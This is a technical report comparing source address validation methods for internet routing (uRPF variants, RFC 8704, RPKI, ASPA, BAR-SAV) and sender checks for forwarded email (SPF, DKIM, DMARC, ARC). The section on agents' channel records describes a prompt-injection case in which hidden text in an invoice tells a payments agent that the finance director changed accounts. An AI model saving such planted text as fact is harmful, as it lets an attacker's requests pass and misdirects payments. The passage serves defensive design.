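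### Algorithm B accepts all customers' prefixes on every customer link

Algorithm B puts all the customer interfaces in one group and builds a single list for them. With the NO_EXPORT tag in place, T would proceed as follows:

1. List the customer interfaces: 1, 2 and 3.
2. Collect every prefix received on them: PM, PN, PD, P1 and P2.
3. Collect every origin that appears on them: M, N, D and C.
4. From the peer and upstream interfaces, collect every prefix with one of those origins. This adds P3, but not PL, because L isn't one of the origins.
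5. Combine the prefixes from steps 2 and 4, and accept the combined list on every customer interface.

The result is PM, PN, PD, P1, P2 and P3 on all three interfaces. T now accepts the packets that C sends through M, because C's routes through N are enough to put C's prefixes on the shared list.

This repair works only if T receives at least one of C's routes from a customer. Suppose C ends its contract with N, announces all its prefixes to L, and keeps NO_EXPORT on everything it announces to M. T then receives C's prefixes only from its peer L. C doesn't appear among the origins on the customer interfaces, so Algorithm B leaves C's prefixes off the list and T again drops C's packets from M.

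The shared list leaves T's other customers and C less protected. A computer in D's network can now write one of C's addresses in the source field, and T will accept the packet on interface 3. If the computer sends DNS queries this way, the answers will flood C. Algorithm A would have dropped those queries. Li and colleagues describe the same weakness in a similar network and find that strict uRPF, feasible-path uRPF and Algorithm A all block the forged packets there.

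Algorithm B still limits D's choice of victims. D can forge addresses belonging to networks on the shared list, but not L's or an unrelated network's. The size of the list depends on T's customer cone, which consists of T, its customers, their customers and so on. In measurements from around 2012 that Sriram and colleagues cite, the cone of a regional provider in Asia contained 1,101 prefixes and that of a very large global provider contained 32,393. Under loose uRPF, D could forge an address in any of the roughly one million routed prefixes.

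Unlike strict uRPF, both algorithms need a separate list for the check and enough memory on the router's interface hardware to hold it. Algorithm B needs more memory than Algorithm A because it puts the whole shared list on every customer interface. Sriram and colleagues estimate that the lists would still take up only a small part of the space providers' routers have for routes.

### Forgery behind a single link

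One network behind M can use another's address, just as a computer in the previous case could use a neighbour's, and even the strictest check at T will miss it. Suppose C hasn't yet added the NO_EXPORT tag, so M still announces P1 to T. Suppose also that M has another customer, E, and doesn't filter its customers' traffic. C sends a packet from an address in P1, and a computer in E's network sends one with the same source address. M forwards both, and they reach T on interface 1.

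Every form of uRPF bases its decision on the source address, the arrival interface and the routing data. These are the same for both packets, so T has to accept both or drop both. More accurate routing data wouldn't help, since the data already correctly show that packets from P1 may arrive from M.

M can tell the packets apart because C and E connect to it on different links. If E has no other provider, strict uRPF on E's link will drop the forged packet. Algorithm B would let it through, because it would also accept C's prefixes on that link. Li and colleagues conclude that the only remedy in such a case is for the network nearer the forger to filter.

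RFC 8704 slightly overstates the protection that strict uRPF gives. In its security section, Sriram and colleagues warn that one network in a customer cone may use another's addresses, but they exempt the strict method from this risk. The exemption holds if the owner and the forger are behind different links. If they share a link, as C and E do, strict uRPF at T passes the forged packet along with the legitimate one. Li and colleagues' draft, which Sriram also co-wrote, corrects this by stating that no method at the higher provider can detect the forgery.

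### What wider acceptance gains and costs

The table below shows where each variant makes improper blocks (legitimate packets dropped) and improper permits (forged packets passed) on a link from a customer.

| Packet | Strict | Feasible-path | Algorithm A | Algorithm B | Loose, ignoring default | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest; this link has carried a route to another of the sender's prefixes but not to this one | Drop | Drop | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
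| Honest; none of the sender's routes arrived on this link, but some arrived from another customer | Drop | Drop | Drop | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Honest; the sender's routes arrived only from a peer or upstream provider | Drop | Drop | Drop | Drop | Pass | Pass |
| Forged, with the address of a network behind the same link | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Forged, with the address of a customer on another link | Drop | Drop | Drop | Pass | Pass | Pass |
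| Forged, with the address of a network outside the customer cone | Drop | Drop | Drop | Drop | Pass | Pass |
| Forged, with an address that has no route | Drop | Drop | Drop | Drop | Drop | Drop, unless a default route covers it |

(The fourth row assumes that the provider's best route to the address uses that link. The two loose columns assume that the router has explicit routes to all announced prefixes.)

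From left to right, a drop sometimes becomes a pass but never the reverse, because each rule accepts every combination of source address and interface that the rule to its left accepts, and usually more. For the same routing data and traffic, a wider rule therefore can't produce more improper blocks or fewer improper permits than a narrower one. How much either error changes depends on which packets use the extra combinations.

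With the NO_EXPORT tag in place, Algorithm A accepts six combinations of prefix and interface at T: one on interface 1, four on interface 2 and one on interface 3. Algorithm B accepts six prefixes on each of three interfaces, or 18 combinations. C needs three of the 12 extra combinations, those that pair its prefixes with interface 1. In this network, only forgers would use the other nine, such as C's prefixes on D's interface.

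T accepts all 12 because its routes don't show that C is a customer of M. If T knew this, it could add the three useful combinations and leave out the other nine. Better data can therefore reduce improper blocks without the extra improper permits. *Source Address Validation Using BGP UPDATEs, ASPA, and ROA (BAR-SAV)* (Sriram, Lubashev and Montgomery, 2026) proposes getting this data from signed records. Both algorithms also fail for source addresses for which no network announces a route, and signed records may help with this separate problem too.

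### RFC 8704's recommendations

Sriram and colleagues recommend a different check for each type of connection:

| Connection | Recommended check |
|---|---|
| Computers on a subnet directly connected to the network | A list of permitted source prefixes |
| A directly connected customer network with one provider and no customers or peers of its own | Strict uRPF |
| Any other customer network | Algorithm B |
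| A peer or an upstream provider | Loose uRPF |

The rule in the second row reduces the forgery that Algorithm B allows. If D had no other provider and no customers or peers, T would use strict uRPF on D's link, and D couldn't forge C's addresses even if T used Algorithm B on its other customer links. Senders behind those other links could still forge C's addresses.

Algorithm A is missing from the table because a provider can't be sure that the algorithm's conditions will keep holding. Sriram and colleagues expect it to work well if all of a provider's customers are multihomed networks without customers of their own. But a customer could start using NO_EXPORT at any time, and the provider may not find out. A provider that chooses Algorithm A anyway should tell its direct customers that it must receive at least one prefix from every network in their customer cones.

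RFC 8704 also recommends that every multihomed network announce to each of its providers at least one of its own prefixes and at least one route for each of its customers. This would meet Algorithm A's conditions and still let networks steer most of their prefixes as they like.

Sriram and colleagues also advise waiting for a set period before removing a prefix from the router's list. BGP routes sometimes disappear briefly, for instance when a connection between two routers restarts, and a router that removed the prefix at once might drop legitimate packets until the route returned. The delay involves the same trade-off on a smaller scale, because an outdated entry leaves room for forgery until it is removed.

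### How the variants performed in simulations

Scaglione and colleagues tested the variants on a simulated internet built from CAIDA's map of customer and peering links between networks. They ran 1,000 trials, each with a randomly chosen honest sender and attacker, both multihomed edge networks. They varied the share of networks running the check from 0% to 99%.

When every network announced all its prefixes to all its providers, strict uRPF was the only method that dropped legitimate traffic. Herzberg, Scaglione and colleagues report in *Simulations of RPF SAV Methods (uRPF and BAR-SAV)*, a presentation from the same project, that feasible-path uRPF also dropped legitimate traffic when networks ran it on links to peers as well as customers. This fits the example in which Y prefers its peer's shorter path and doesn't announce P1 to X.

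When senders announced some prefixes to only some providers, strict and feasible-path uRPF both dropped legitimate packets. Algorithm A dropped none and caught about as much forged traffic as strict uRPF. But when senders announced nothing to one provider, every variant without signed route data dropped a significant amount of legitimate traffic. Algorithm B, which RFC 8704 recommends for this situation, was among them. The provider in this scenario had to be picked at random because most real cases don't appear in public data, so the result doesn't give the error rate on the real internet.

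These results make Algorithm A the better choice for a provider that knows its customers' routing well and can get them to announce at least one prefix on every link. A provider without that knowledge has more reason to choose Algorithm B, but should still expect some customer complaints.

A router can't detect its own mistakes, and Li and colleagues note that operators have to find them through reports from affected networks. A customer whose packets disappear will probably call its provider, while the victim of a forged packet is often in another network and can't tell which provider let it out. So providers probably hear about far more improper blocks than improper permits, which pushes them towards looser checks or none at all.

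The two algorithms were meant to ease providers' fear of blocking their own customers. But more than five years after RFC 8704 appeared, Li, Qin and colleagues (2025) reported in *Gap Analysis, Problem Statement, and Requirements for Inter-Domain SAV* that nobody had yet deployed enhanced feasible-path uRPF on the internet.

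## Missing and false routes: content delivery servers and hijacked addresses

All the versions of uRPF in the previous case depend on routing data, though they use it in different ways. If a legitimate sender's route is missing from the data, the check drops that sender's packets. If an attacker has added a false route, the check passes the attacker's packets and may drop packets from the real owner of the addresses.

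### An answer from an unannounced address

A content delivery network (CDN) keeps copies of web pages and videos in many places so that users can download them from nearby. Many CDNs use anycast, in which several sites share one IP address and routers send each request to the closest site that announces it. Li and colleagues explain that usually only well-connected sites announce the address, while smaller edge servers near users deliver the content. In direct server return, an edge server replies straight to the user with the anycast address as its source, even though its own network doesn't announce that address.

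A simplified version of their example has four networks. Network E hosts an edge server and buys access from provider V. V also serves the viewer, and buys access itself from a larger provider, W. W connects to H, the CDN's main site. H announces the prefix PS, which contains the anycast address, and E announces only its own prefix, PE. The viewer now asks for a video:

1. The viewer sends a request to the anycast address. V forwards it to W, and W forwards it to H.
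2. A server at H picks the edge server in E as the best one for this viewer. It wraps the request in a second packet addressed to PE and sends that through W and V to E.
3. The edge server unwraps the request and sends the video towards the viewer. It puts the anycast address in the source field, because the viewer's computer expects the answer to come from there.
4. The first packet of the video reaches V on the link from E.

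V has received these routes:

| Interface | Neighbour | Prefixes received |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | E (customer) | PE with origin E |
| 2 | W (upstream provider) | PS with origin H |

Under strict uRPF, V drops the packet because it arrived on interface 1, while V's route to the source address uses interface 2. Feasible-path uRPF drops it too, because E has never announced a route to PS on interface 1. Algorithms A and B also accept other prefixes of the networks behind V's customer links, but they still drop the packet because PS belongs to H, which isn't behind any of those links. (If H were another of V's customers, Algorithm B would accept the packet, because it pools all customers' prefixes.) Only loose uRPF lets the video through, since V has a route to PS through W, but it would also let E forge almost any other address.

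E could make the stricter checks work by announcing PS, but then nearby users' requests would go straight to E instead of to H, which is supposed to assign them to servers. The CDN's operator may therefore never want E to announce PS.

This omission is harder to repair than the ones in the previous case. When C used the NO_EXPORT tag, T could still find C's prefixes in routes from another neighbour. Here no route links E to PS, so even a better algorithm can't infer from the routes that E may use the address. Li and colleagues make the same point about uRPF in general, that its algorithms have improved but still use only BGP data.

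Traffic other than video is also affected. *A Profile for Traffic Origin Authorizations (TOAs)* (Qin, Maddison and colleagues, 2026) describes companies that hire a "scrubbing" service to protect them from traffic floods. The service announces the company's prefix, filters the incoming traffic and passes the clean part to the company through a tunnel. The company then replies through its usual provider, which may have no route to that prefix on the company's link. Some networks also send from prefixes that nobody announces, and even loose uRPF drops those packets.

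### How a false route affects the check

BGP itself does not check whether a network is authorized to announce a prefix. In a route hijack, a network announces a prefix that belongs to someone else, and other networks start sending it the owner's traffic.

Suppose V has another customer, Z, on interface 3 and doesn't filter Z's announcements. Z announces a prefix that belongs to a bank, which V normally reaches through W on interface 2. V prefers the new route, so its table now returns interface 3 for the bank's addresses. Packets that Z sends with those addresses as their source now pass strict uRPF, which is an improper permit. The bank's genuine packets arrive on interface 2, where strict uRPF drops them, which is an improper block.

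A looser check on interface 2 would accept the bank's packets. Feasible-path uRPF would do so because V still holds W's route as an alternative, and loose uRPF would too. But no version of the check would stop Z's packets on interface 3.

Z also receives the replies, so unlike an attacker who only forges a source address, Z can complete a two-way exchange. Z could therefore pass an active challenge, unless the answer also requires a key.

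### Spammers with short-lived routes

Sending email requires a two-way connection, so a spammer who uses someone else's IP address needs a route that brings replies back. In *Understanding the Network-Level Behavior of Spammers* (2006), Ramachandran and Feamster documented spammers who created such a route for just long enough to send their mail.

Researchers registered a domain with no legitimate email addresses, so that everything it received was spam, and collected more than 10 million messages from August 2004 to the end of 2005. They also recorded the BGP routes that reached the same network. On 30 September 2005, an autonomous system registered to a Japanese provider announced 61.0.0.0/8, a block of almost 17 million addresses. Spam arrived from addresses in the block, and then the route disappeared, all within about 15 minutes. Networks in Indianapolis and Sofia repeatedly announced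 two other blocks of the same size.

Although others might notice such a large block, Ramachandran and Feamster point out that providers' route filters are less likely to block large prefixes than small ones. The spammers could also use each address only once, which made blocklists less effective. Because routers prefer the route for the smallest matching block, a /8 captures traffic only for addresses that nobody announces in a smaller block. Many of the spammers' addresses were in allocated but unannounced space.

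uRPF would have passed this mail if the packets came in by the same direction as the false route. Loose uRPF would have done no better, even though dropping packets from unannounced addresses is its main use. It would have dropped them before the announcement, but during those few minutes the addresses had a route. By the time anyone complained, the route had gone and the complaint led nowhere.

The technique accounted for a small share of spam. In a closer analysis of September to December 2005, about 1% of the spam came from routes that lasted less than a day, and the share rose to 10% when the technique was most active. Those figures may be too high, because some short-lived routes are mistakes and some of the spam probably came from infected computers that happened to be behind short-lived routes. But the study observed only one domain, and others may have received more spam sent this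 way. Hijackers still target unused addresses. Spamhaus' *The NTT network that isn't NTT* describes a network posing as the Japanese carrier NTT that hijacked dormant address ranges belonging to Siemens and others.

### A hijack campaign in 2026

Hijackers have since learned to announce routes that still list the true owner. BGPKIT's *A 2026 BGP Hijack Campaign Against Chinese ISPs* (2026), drawing on public routing archives, describes two autonomous systems that used two techniques between 10 June and 14 October 2026.

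At first they announced 13 blocks of 256 addresses each, from within the address space of China Mobile, China Unicom and China Telecom, with a forged origin (the network where a route starts). From 19 July they forged paths instead. The routes listed the real carrier as the origin and AS402425 as the next network, as if it were the carrier's provider. These forged paths first covered six large China Unicom blocks and then, in one snapshot, 1,294 China Mobile prefixes. The number later settled at 225, then fell to 76 before the routes disappeared.

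BGPKIT studied the announcements, not any packets that may have followed them. Under uRPF, a router that chose one of the forged paths would have expected packets with the carrier's source addresses to arrive from the direction of AS402425.

Algorithm A could have made matters worse. If a provider received a single forged path on a customer link, the algorithm would find the carrier among the origins on that link and add all the carrier's known prefixes to the link's list. The customer could then forge addresses from hundreds of prefixes. Grouping prefixes by origin helps honest customers with several providers, but it also increases the damage a false route can do. RFC 8704 assumes that operators have already filtered their routes and possibly validated the origins, but origin validation would not have caught these forged paths.

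### Routes that have expired

A route that was true when a router learned it can also be false an hour later. RFC 8704 advises that a router wait before removing a withdrawn prefix, but the wait has no standard length, so operators have to choose one from experience.

The delay gives hijackers extra time. Suppose a router waits an hour before it stops accepting addresses from a withdrawn route, and a spammer announces a block for ten minutes. The router will accept packets with those source addresses on the spammer's link for 70 minutes. In the last 60, the spammer can't send email because replies no longer arrive, but can still launch floods and reflection attacks. Strict uRPF avoids this because it checks the forwarding table directly, and the router deletes the withdrawn route from that table at once.

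New routes call for the opposite treatment. Li and colleagues want routers to add new prefixes quickly and remove old ones slowly, so that errors while routes are changing are more likely to be improper permits. They also say a newly restarted router should wait for its routes to settle before building its first list. Otherwise it would drop packets from networks whose routes it hadn't yet received.

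### What signed routing records prove

Operators can check many routes against the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), a system of certificates tied to the five regional registries that hand out addresses. Only the holder of a prefix can get a certificate for signing statements about it.

The most common signed statement is the route origin authorization (ROA), in which the holder names an autonomous system that may announce the prefix. A router that performs origin validation rejects an announcement if ROAs exist for the prefix but none matches the announced origin. According to *A first look at common RPKI publication practices* (2025), ROAs covered almost 60% of all prefixes. Origin validation could have stopped the first technique in the Chinese campaign wherever the carriers had published ROAs and other networks checked them. It couldn't have stopped the second, because the origin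 in the forged paths was genuine. Caletka (2026) told a network operators' meeting that origin validation doesn't protect against forged paths.

A newer record, the Autonomous System Provider Authorization (ASPA), partly addresses this gap. *A Profile for Autonomous System Provider Authorization* (Snijders, Azimov and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a signed object in which the holder of an AS number names its transit providers. If China Mobile had published an ASPA that didn't include AS402425, a router could have detected the false link in the path. An attacker can still invent a link to a network that has published no ASPA.

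Few networks have published one so far. *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (APNIC, 2026) put the share at about 0.5% of autonomous systems in February 2026. Adoption has grown quickly from a low base. *Six Months of ASPA* (Bruijnzeels, 2026) reported more than 1,000 objects in the European registry's region since the registry added ASPA to its website in November 2025. The rules for checking paths are nearly finished but are not yet a standard. The working group had agreed on a draft, *BGP AS_PATH Verification Based on Autonomous System Provider Authorization (ASPA) Objects* (Azimov, Bogomazov and colleagues, 2026), by early August 2026, and Azimov and colleagues published a further draft later that month.

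### Building the list from signed records

The BAR-SAV draft of July 2026, in which Sriram and colleagues propose an update to RFC 8704, uses ROAs and ASPAs together with BGP routes to decide which source addresses to accept on a link. For a customer link, it works as follows:

1. Start with the customer's own AS number.
2. Add every network that names a network already in the set as its provider, either in an ASPA or through its position in a BGP path.
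3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing new.
4. Collect every prefix that a network in the set may announce according to a ROA, or does announce in BGP.
5. Accept those prefixes, and any the operator has added by hand, as source addresses on the link.

This would have solved T's problem in the previous case, where the NO_EXPORT tag hid from T that C was a customer of M. If C had published an ASPA naming M as a provider and ROAs for its three prefixes, T would have added exactly those prefixes to M's link. T would not have had to add them to D's link, which Algorithm B did have to do.

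For direct server return, the CDN has to publish an extra ROA that allows E to announce PS, even if E never announces it. When V builds the list for its link to E, it finds this ROA and adds PS, so the video gets through.

But the extra ROA that fixes the missing route also makes it easier for hijackers to create a false one, as Qin and colleagues explain. An attacker, X, can announce a path to PS that runs through X to E. Origin validation accepts it because the ROA lists E as a permitted origin. ASPA could expose the false link between E and X, but only if E has published a record, and a small network that hosts somebody else's server may not have.

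Sriram and colleagues, by contrast, write that the extra ROA helps to prevent hijacking. Both views can be right. Publishing a prefix's first ROA limits who can announce it without failing validation, but if the main site already has a ROA, adding a second origin can only give an attacker more origins to claim.

Qin and colleagues propose a separate record, the Traffic Origin Authorization (TOA), which allows a network to send packets from a prefix without allowing it to announce the prefix. The version of 17 August 2026 is an individual proposal, so it may never become a standard. Its appeal is that it separates two permissions that a ROA combines:

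| Record | Who signs it | What a valid signature proves | What remains unproven |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROA | Holder of the prefix | The holder allows a particular network to announce the prefix | That a given announcement came from that network |
| ASPA | Holder of the AS number | The holder names these networks as its providers | Which packets really came over those links |
| TOA (proposed) | Holder of the prefix | The holder allows a particular network to send from the prefix | That a given packet came from that network |

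All three signatures cover the data behind the check and not the packets themselves, so they don't stop forgery behind a single link.

BAR-SAV is also vulnerable to some false routes while few networks have signed records. A forged path can make a carrier look like a hijacker's customer, and step 4 would then add the carrier's prefixes to the hijacker's link. Sriram and colleagues require routers to leave out routes that fail validation, but a forged path doesn't fail if the carrier has published no ASPA to contradict it. As a further safeguard, they let a provider refuse a customer's source addresses on every link except the customer's, whatever BGP routes arrive there, if the customer's ASPA lists no other provider and the ROAs for its prefixes name no outside network.

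The signed records can become unavailable too. Under the draft, routers should keep using the latest stored copy and fall back on loose uRPF if they can't get the data they need. The fallback avoids cutting off honest customers during an outage but removes most of the protection until the data return.

### The requirements of July 2026

The IETF's SAVNET working group is deciding what any replacement for uRPF should achieve. The 19 July 2026 version of its draft, by Li and colleagues, requires a new method to block less legitimate traffic, admit less spoofed traffic, update itself automatically, and work during routing changes. The method must also benefit early adopters before all other networks have adopted it.

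The draft distinguishes information that already exists for routing, such as BGP routes and ROAs, from information that operators would create just for checking source addresses. Its most relevant requirement for missing and false routes is that the new kind be protected against anyone who tries to insert or alter it. In *Early Review of draft-ietf-savnet-inter-domain-problem-statement-20*, Dunbar (2026), a reviewer from the IETF's routing area, asked for a clearer account of how far a router should trust each kind.

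Dunbar also asked whether a new method has to avoid every improper block. In the revision four days later, the introduction still says that a method "must achieve" this in certain scenarios, while the detailed requirements say that it "must seek to achieve" it. The stricter wording would be hard to meet without help from senders because, as the CDN example shows, a router can't accept a permitted address it has no way of learning about. The document is still a draft and will not define a new check.

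### Who can edit an agent's channel record

An agent's channel record can have the same faults as a routing table. If the record lacks the finance director's new account, the payments agent will refuse genuine requests from it, just as V dropped the video. If an attacker adds an account under the director's name, the agent will accept the attacker's requests. If that account replaces the director's real one, the agent will also refuse the director's requests.

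False entries may also last longer than false routes. When a routing table is wrong, traffic often goes astray and someone complains. A channel record has no purpose except the check, so a false entry causes no trouble until the attacker uses it. That makes the draft requirement to protect purpose-built data at least as important for agents. How easily an attacker can add an entry depends on where the operator keeps the record:

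- **In the agent's memory.** An agent that can rewrite its own notes can also rewrite the record. An invoice might contain hidden text telling the agent that the director has changed accounts. If the agent saves this as a fact, the attacker's next request will pass. The check would then depend on the model's resistance to prompt injection, which is the very weakness it should compensate for.
- **In a configuration file.** This is safer if only the operator can change the file. But an agent that can run commands on the same computer may be able to edit it, so the operator has to block that access outside the model.
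- **In a public registry.** If anyone can add an entry under any name, the registry has the same flaw as BGP without origin validation. A signature can show that the holder of a name approved a channel, provided that the registry first establishes who holds the name.

A 2026 attack on a software company shows how a false public record can mislead programs that act automatically. Kentik's *Latest BGP Hijack Targets Hosting Software Vendor* describes a hijack of addresses belonging to Softaculous, which makes the virtual machine manager Virtualizor. The attacker used the hijack to obtain a fraudulent TLS certificate, the credential a server uses to prove its name to programs that connect to it. Certificate issuers commonly test whether an applicant controls a domain by contacting the server at its address, so whoever controls the route to that address can pass the test. With the certificate,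 the attacker delivered a malicious Virtualizor update to some of the company's customers.

The attacker altered routes rather than a channel record, and the targets were not AI agents. However, an agent that relied on a public directory could face the same sequence, in which an attacker uses one false entry to obtain a genuine credential that later checks accept.

Operators of agents can borrow two precautions from the routing cases. They can keep a history of every change to the record and who made it, because an attacker could add an account, send a request and then delete the account, as the spammers did with their routes. They can also separate the permissions that a ROA combines. For example, an assistant's account could be allowed to submit payment requests for the director but not to add new channels in the director's name.

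Delayed deletion is a poor model for agents, though. Routers wait because a withdrawn route often comes back within minutes. A company that removes an employee's account from the record usually wants to end that person's access, and any delay leaves time for misuse.

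## Forwarded email: sender checks when messages pass through intermediaries

Email is a closer precedent than packet routing for AI agents, which pass on one another's requests in altered form. Mail servers and mailing lists store messages, change them and send them out again, sometimes under another name, whereas routers pass packets on without editing their contents.

An email has two claimed origins. Before transmitting the message, the sending server gives an envelope sender, which email standards also call the reverse-path. This is the address that should receive a bounce (a notice that delivery failed). The message itself has a From line, which the reader sees. A sender can write any address in either place, and the two often differ for legitimate reasons.

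### Asking whether the sender exists

Callout verification tests the envelope sender by contacting its mail server. Suppose a server receives a message whose envelope sender is ana@example.com. It connects to the mail server for example.com and starts to send Ana a message. If example.com accepts her address as a recipient, the receiving server disconnects without sending a message and accepts the original one. If example.com refuses the address, the receiving server rejects the original message. Postfix, a mail server program that offers callouts, delays a message by up to six seconds the first time it checks an address, then stores the result.

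A successful callout shows at most that example.com would accept a reply to Ana. Even that is uncertain, because some servers accept every address at this stage and reject the bad ones later. Levine says in *Sender Address Verification* that his own server does this. The callout also doesn't refer to the message being checked, so example.com can't report that Ana didn't send it. A spammer who forges a real person's address therefore passes, much as loose uRPF passes any source address that has a route. Unlike an active challenge, which would at least require the sender to return a secret, a callout requires nothing from the sender.

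Spammers have plenty of real addresses, since they keep lists of people to spam. Justin Mason, who worked on the spam filter SpamAssassin, argues in jmason.ie's *Sender Address Verification considered harmful* (2007) that callouts pushed spammers from invented sender addresses to these real ones. The owners of those addresses then got bounces from spam sent to other people, in addition to the spam they received themselves.

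Callouts also cause some legitimate mail to be blocked. Some servers refuse anything that looks like a bounce from forged mail, and a callout looks much like one. Postfix treats an address as bad if the callout is refused for any reason, and its documentation warns administrators that they are likely to lose legitimate mail if they turn on the check for all senders.

Callouts put much of their load on servers that had no part in the exchange. Levine estimated that over 90% of mail was spam with forged addresses, so about 90% of callouts would go to the servers of people who had sent nothing. In NANOG's *and other email grief*, a 2004 discussion among network operators, one participant objected that callouts effectively doubled the load from spam, and another replied that servers could store the answers.

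Marc Perkel, who ran a spam filter for about 4,000 domains, defended callouts in a comment on Levine's article. His system checked fewer than 0.5% of messages and made 50,000 callouts a day without being blocklisted. Callouts used that sparingly put much less load on other servers, but they still can't detect a stolen address. Levine reports that every large provider that had used callouts, including Verizon, gave them up.

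*Slicing Spam with Occam's Razor* (Fleizach, Voelker and Savage, 2007) proposed a protocol, Occam, that checks whether the claimed domain sent the message. Each domain keeps a log of the messages it has sent. The receiving server sends the claimed domain the message's identifier and From address, and the domain replies with the recipient's address from its log. If the domain has no record of the message, or the recipient doesn't match, the receiver treats the mail as forged. A spammer could no longer pass by using Ana's address, because example.com would find no record of the message.

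Occam would still send queries to domains whose names had been forged. Fleizach and colleagues estimated 800 bytes of extra traffic per message, or about 136 terabytes for the 171 billion messages then sent each day. They conceded that attackers could flood a domain with queries by forging its name, but argued that anyone able to send that much mail could flood the domain directly. Some honest senders would also fail the check, such as a computer that sends its own mail but is only sometimes online to answer queries.

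### Checking the server that connects

The Sender Policy Framework (SPF) avoids contacting the claimed sender's mail server. As Kitterman (2014), in *RFC 7208*, specifies, a domain's owner publishes a list of the servers that may send mail for it. The list is in the Domain Name System, where any receiver can look it up. For example, example.com might publish this record:

`v=spf1 ip4:192.0.2.1 ip4:192.0.2.129 -all`

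The record authorises two IP addresses, and "-all" means that mail from any other IP address should fail. When a server connects and gives ana@example.com as the envelope sender, the receiver checks whether the server's IP address is one of the two. A spammer using Ana's address from 203.0.113.50 fails this check, even though her address is real.

SPF is a reverse-path check in the broad sense because it compares the claimed sender with the connection the message arrived on. Kitterman writes that the risk of a false connecting address is nil in a modern, correctly configured system.

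SPF checks whether a server may send mail for a domain, but it doesn't identify which person at that domain sent the message. If Ana and a colleague use the same server, SPF can't distinguish their messages, so the server has to stop them from using each other's addresses. SPF also doesn't check the From line that the reader sees, so a spammer can pass SPF with their own domain in the envelope and put a bank's address in the From line.

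### A message through a forwarding address

Ben has an address from his university's alumni association, ben@example.org, which forwards everything to his mailbox at example.net. Ana writes to the alumni address:

1. Ana's server connects to the alumni server from 192.0.2.1, with ana@example.com as the envelope sender. The address is on example.com's list, so SPF passes.
2. The alumni server connects to example.net from its own address, 198.51.100.20. It keeps ana@example.com as the envelope sender so that any bounce will reach Ana.
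3. The server at example.net looks up example.com's list, doesn't find 198.51.100.20, and records an SPF failure.

If example.net rejects the message, the block is improper, because Ana did send it and example.com's list correctly names the servers she uses. But SPF tests only the last server to connect, which here is the forwarder's. Ana's domain can't easily fix this by listing the alumni server, because Ben set up the forwarding and Ana may not know about it.

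Ben does know, and Kitterman suggests that mailbox owners have the receiving server skip SPF for forwarders they trust. The forwarder then has to do the checking. If the alumni server accepts a message forged in Ana's name, it will forward it from the same IP address and with the same envelope sender as a real one, so example.net's SPF check can't tell the two apart. Large providers also can't keep a complete list of the forwarding services their users have chosen.

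The alumni server could instead replace the envelope sender with an address of its own. SPF would then pass, but this would only show that the alumni association sent the message. The association would also have to return any bounces to Ana.

### A signature that travels with the message

DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) adds a signature to the message itself. Ana's server signs the body and some of the header lines with a private key, and example.com publishes the matching public key. The signature doesn't depend on which server delivers the message, so if the alumni server forwards the text unchanged, example.net can still verify that it came from Ana's domain.

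The signature helps only if the receiver reads it. Kitterman allows a server to reject mail for an SPF failure before accepting the content, which saves bandwidth. A server that does so will reject Ana's forwarded message without receiving the signature that would have let it pass.

A message passes Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance (DMARC) if SPF or DKIM succeeds for a domain that matches the one in the From line. *RFC 7960* (Martin, Lear and colleagues, 2016) calls this match alignment. In strict mode the domains must be identical, while in relaxed mode they need only belong to the same organisation. The domain's owner also publishes a policy for mail that fails, such as "p=none" to request no action or "p=reject" to ask receivers to refuse it.

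Ana's forwarded message passes DMARC because her DKIM signature is intact. The spammer's message, which showed a bank's address in the From line, fails because its SPF result is for the spammer's own domain.

### The same message through a mailing list

Suppose Ana now posts to a gardening list that Ben subscribes to. The list software adds "[garden]" to the subject line and unsubscribe instructions at the bottom of the message, then sends it to Ben with the list's address as the envelope sender. Ana's address stays in the From line.

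SPF passes for the list's domain, but that domain doesn't match example.com. The DKIM signature is no longer valid because the subject and body have changed. The message therefore fails DMARC. If example.com publishes "p=reject", Ben's server may refuse a message that Ana wrote and Ben asked to receive.

The refusal, which results from a policy that Ana's provider set, can also make Ben lose access to the list. Martin and colleagues explain that list software may treat such rejections as a sign that a subscriber's mailbox no longer works, and suspend or remove the subscriber.

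An intermediary can accidentally break a signature. Some servers re-encode a message, which changes its characters but not its meaning, correct a badly formatted date, or remove an attachment that might be harmful. DKIM's relaxed setting tolerates small changes in spacing but not these edits. DKIM also has an option that lets others add text at the end without breaking the signature, but Martin and colleagues discourage its use because an attacker could add text too.

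The table compares the routes, assuming that the forwarding address leaves the text alone.

| Route from Ana to Ben | SPF | Ana's DKIM signature | DMARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Pass for Ana's domain | Valid | Pass for Ana's domain |
| Forwarding address that keeps the envelope sender | Fail | Valid | Pass for Ana's domain |
| Forwarding address that substitutes its own envelope sender | Pass for the forwarder's domain | Valid | Pass for Ana's domain |
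| List that adds a tag and footer | Pass for the list's domain | Broken | Fail |
| List that also puts its own address in the From line | Pass for the list's domain | Broken | Pass for the list's domain |

Many lists have adopted the workaround in the last row. They usually keep Ana's name as the display name, which no check covers, so Ben has to trust that the list verified her. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that the workaround may partly defeat the purpose of DMARC. A list could instead stop editing messages, but its members may want the tags and footers. It could also refuse posts from domains with strict policies, but that would shut out people like Ana.

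### DMARC, ARC and DKIM2 in 2026

*IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* (2026) reports that three new documents put DMARC on the IETF's standards track on 20 May 2026. The 2015 version was only informational and had no formal IETF endorsement, according to The Rejected Folder's *New RFC 9989 for DMARC and updated guidance for postmasters*.

The new core specification takes account of the damage to forwarded mail. In *RFC 9989*, Herr and Levine (2026) tell receivers not to reject a message that fails DMARC solely because the domain publishes "p=reject", and advise general-purpose email domains not to publish that policy. If receivers follow this advice, they should block less legitimate mail, but they will rely more on spam filters to catch forgeries.

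The Authenticated Received Chain (ARC), an experimental protocol from 2019, is designed to preserve the evidence that an intermediary destroys. *ARC Email Authentication in 2026* (Azad, 2026) describes how a forwarder passes on the SPF, DKIM and DMARC results. The gardening list could record that Ana's signature was valid on arrival, sign that record, and then add its footer. Ben's server would have to decide whether to trust the list, because a spammer could also run a list and sign false results.

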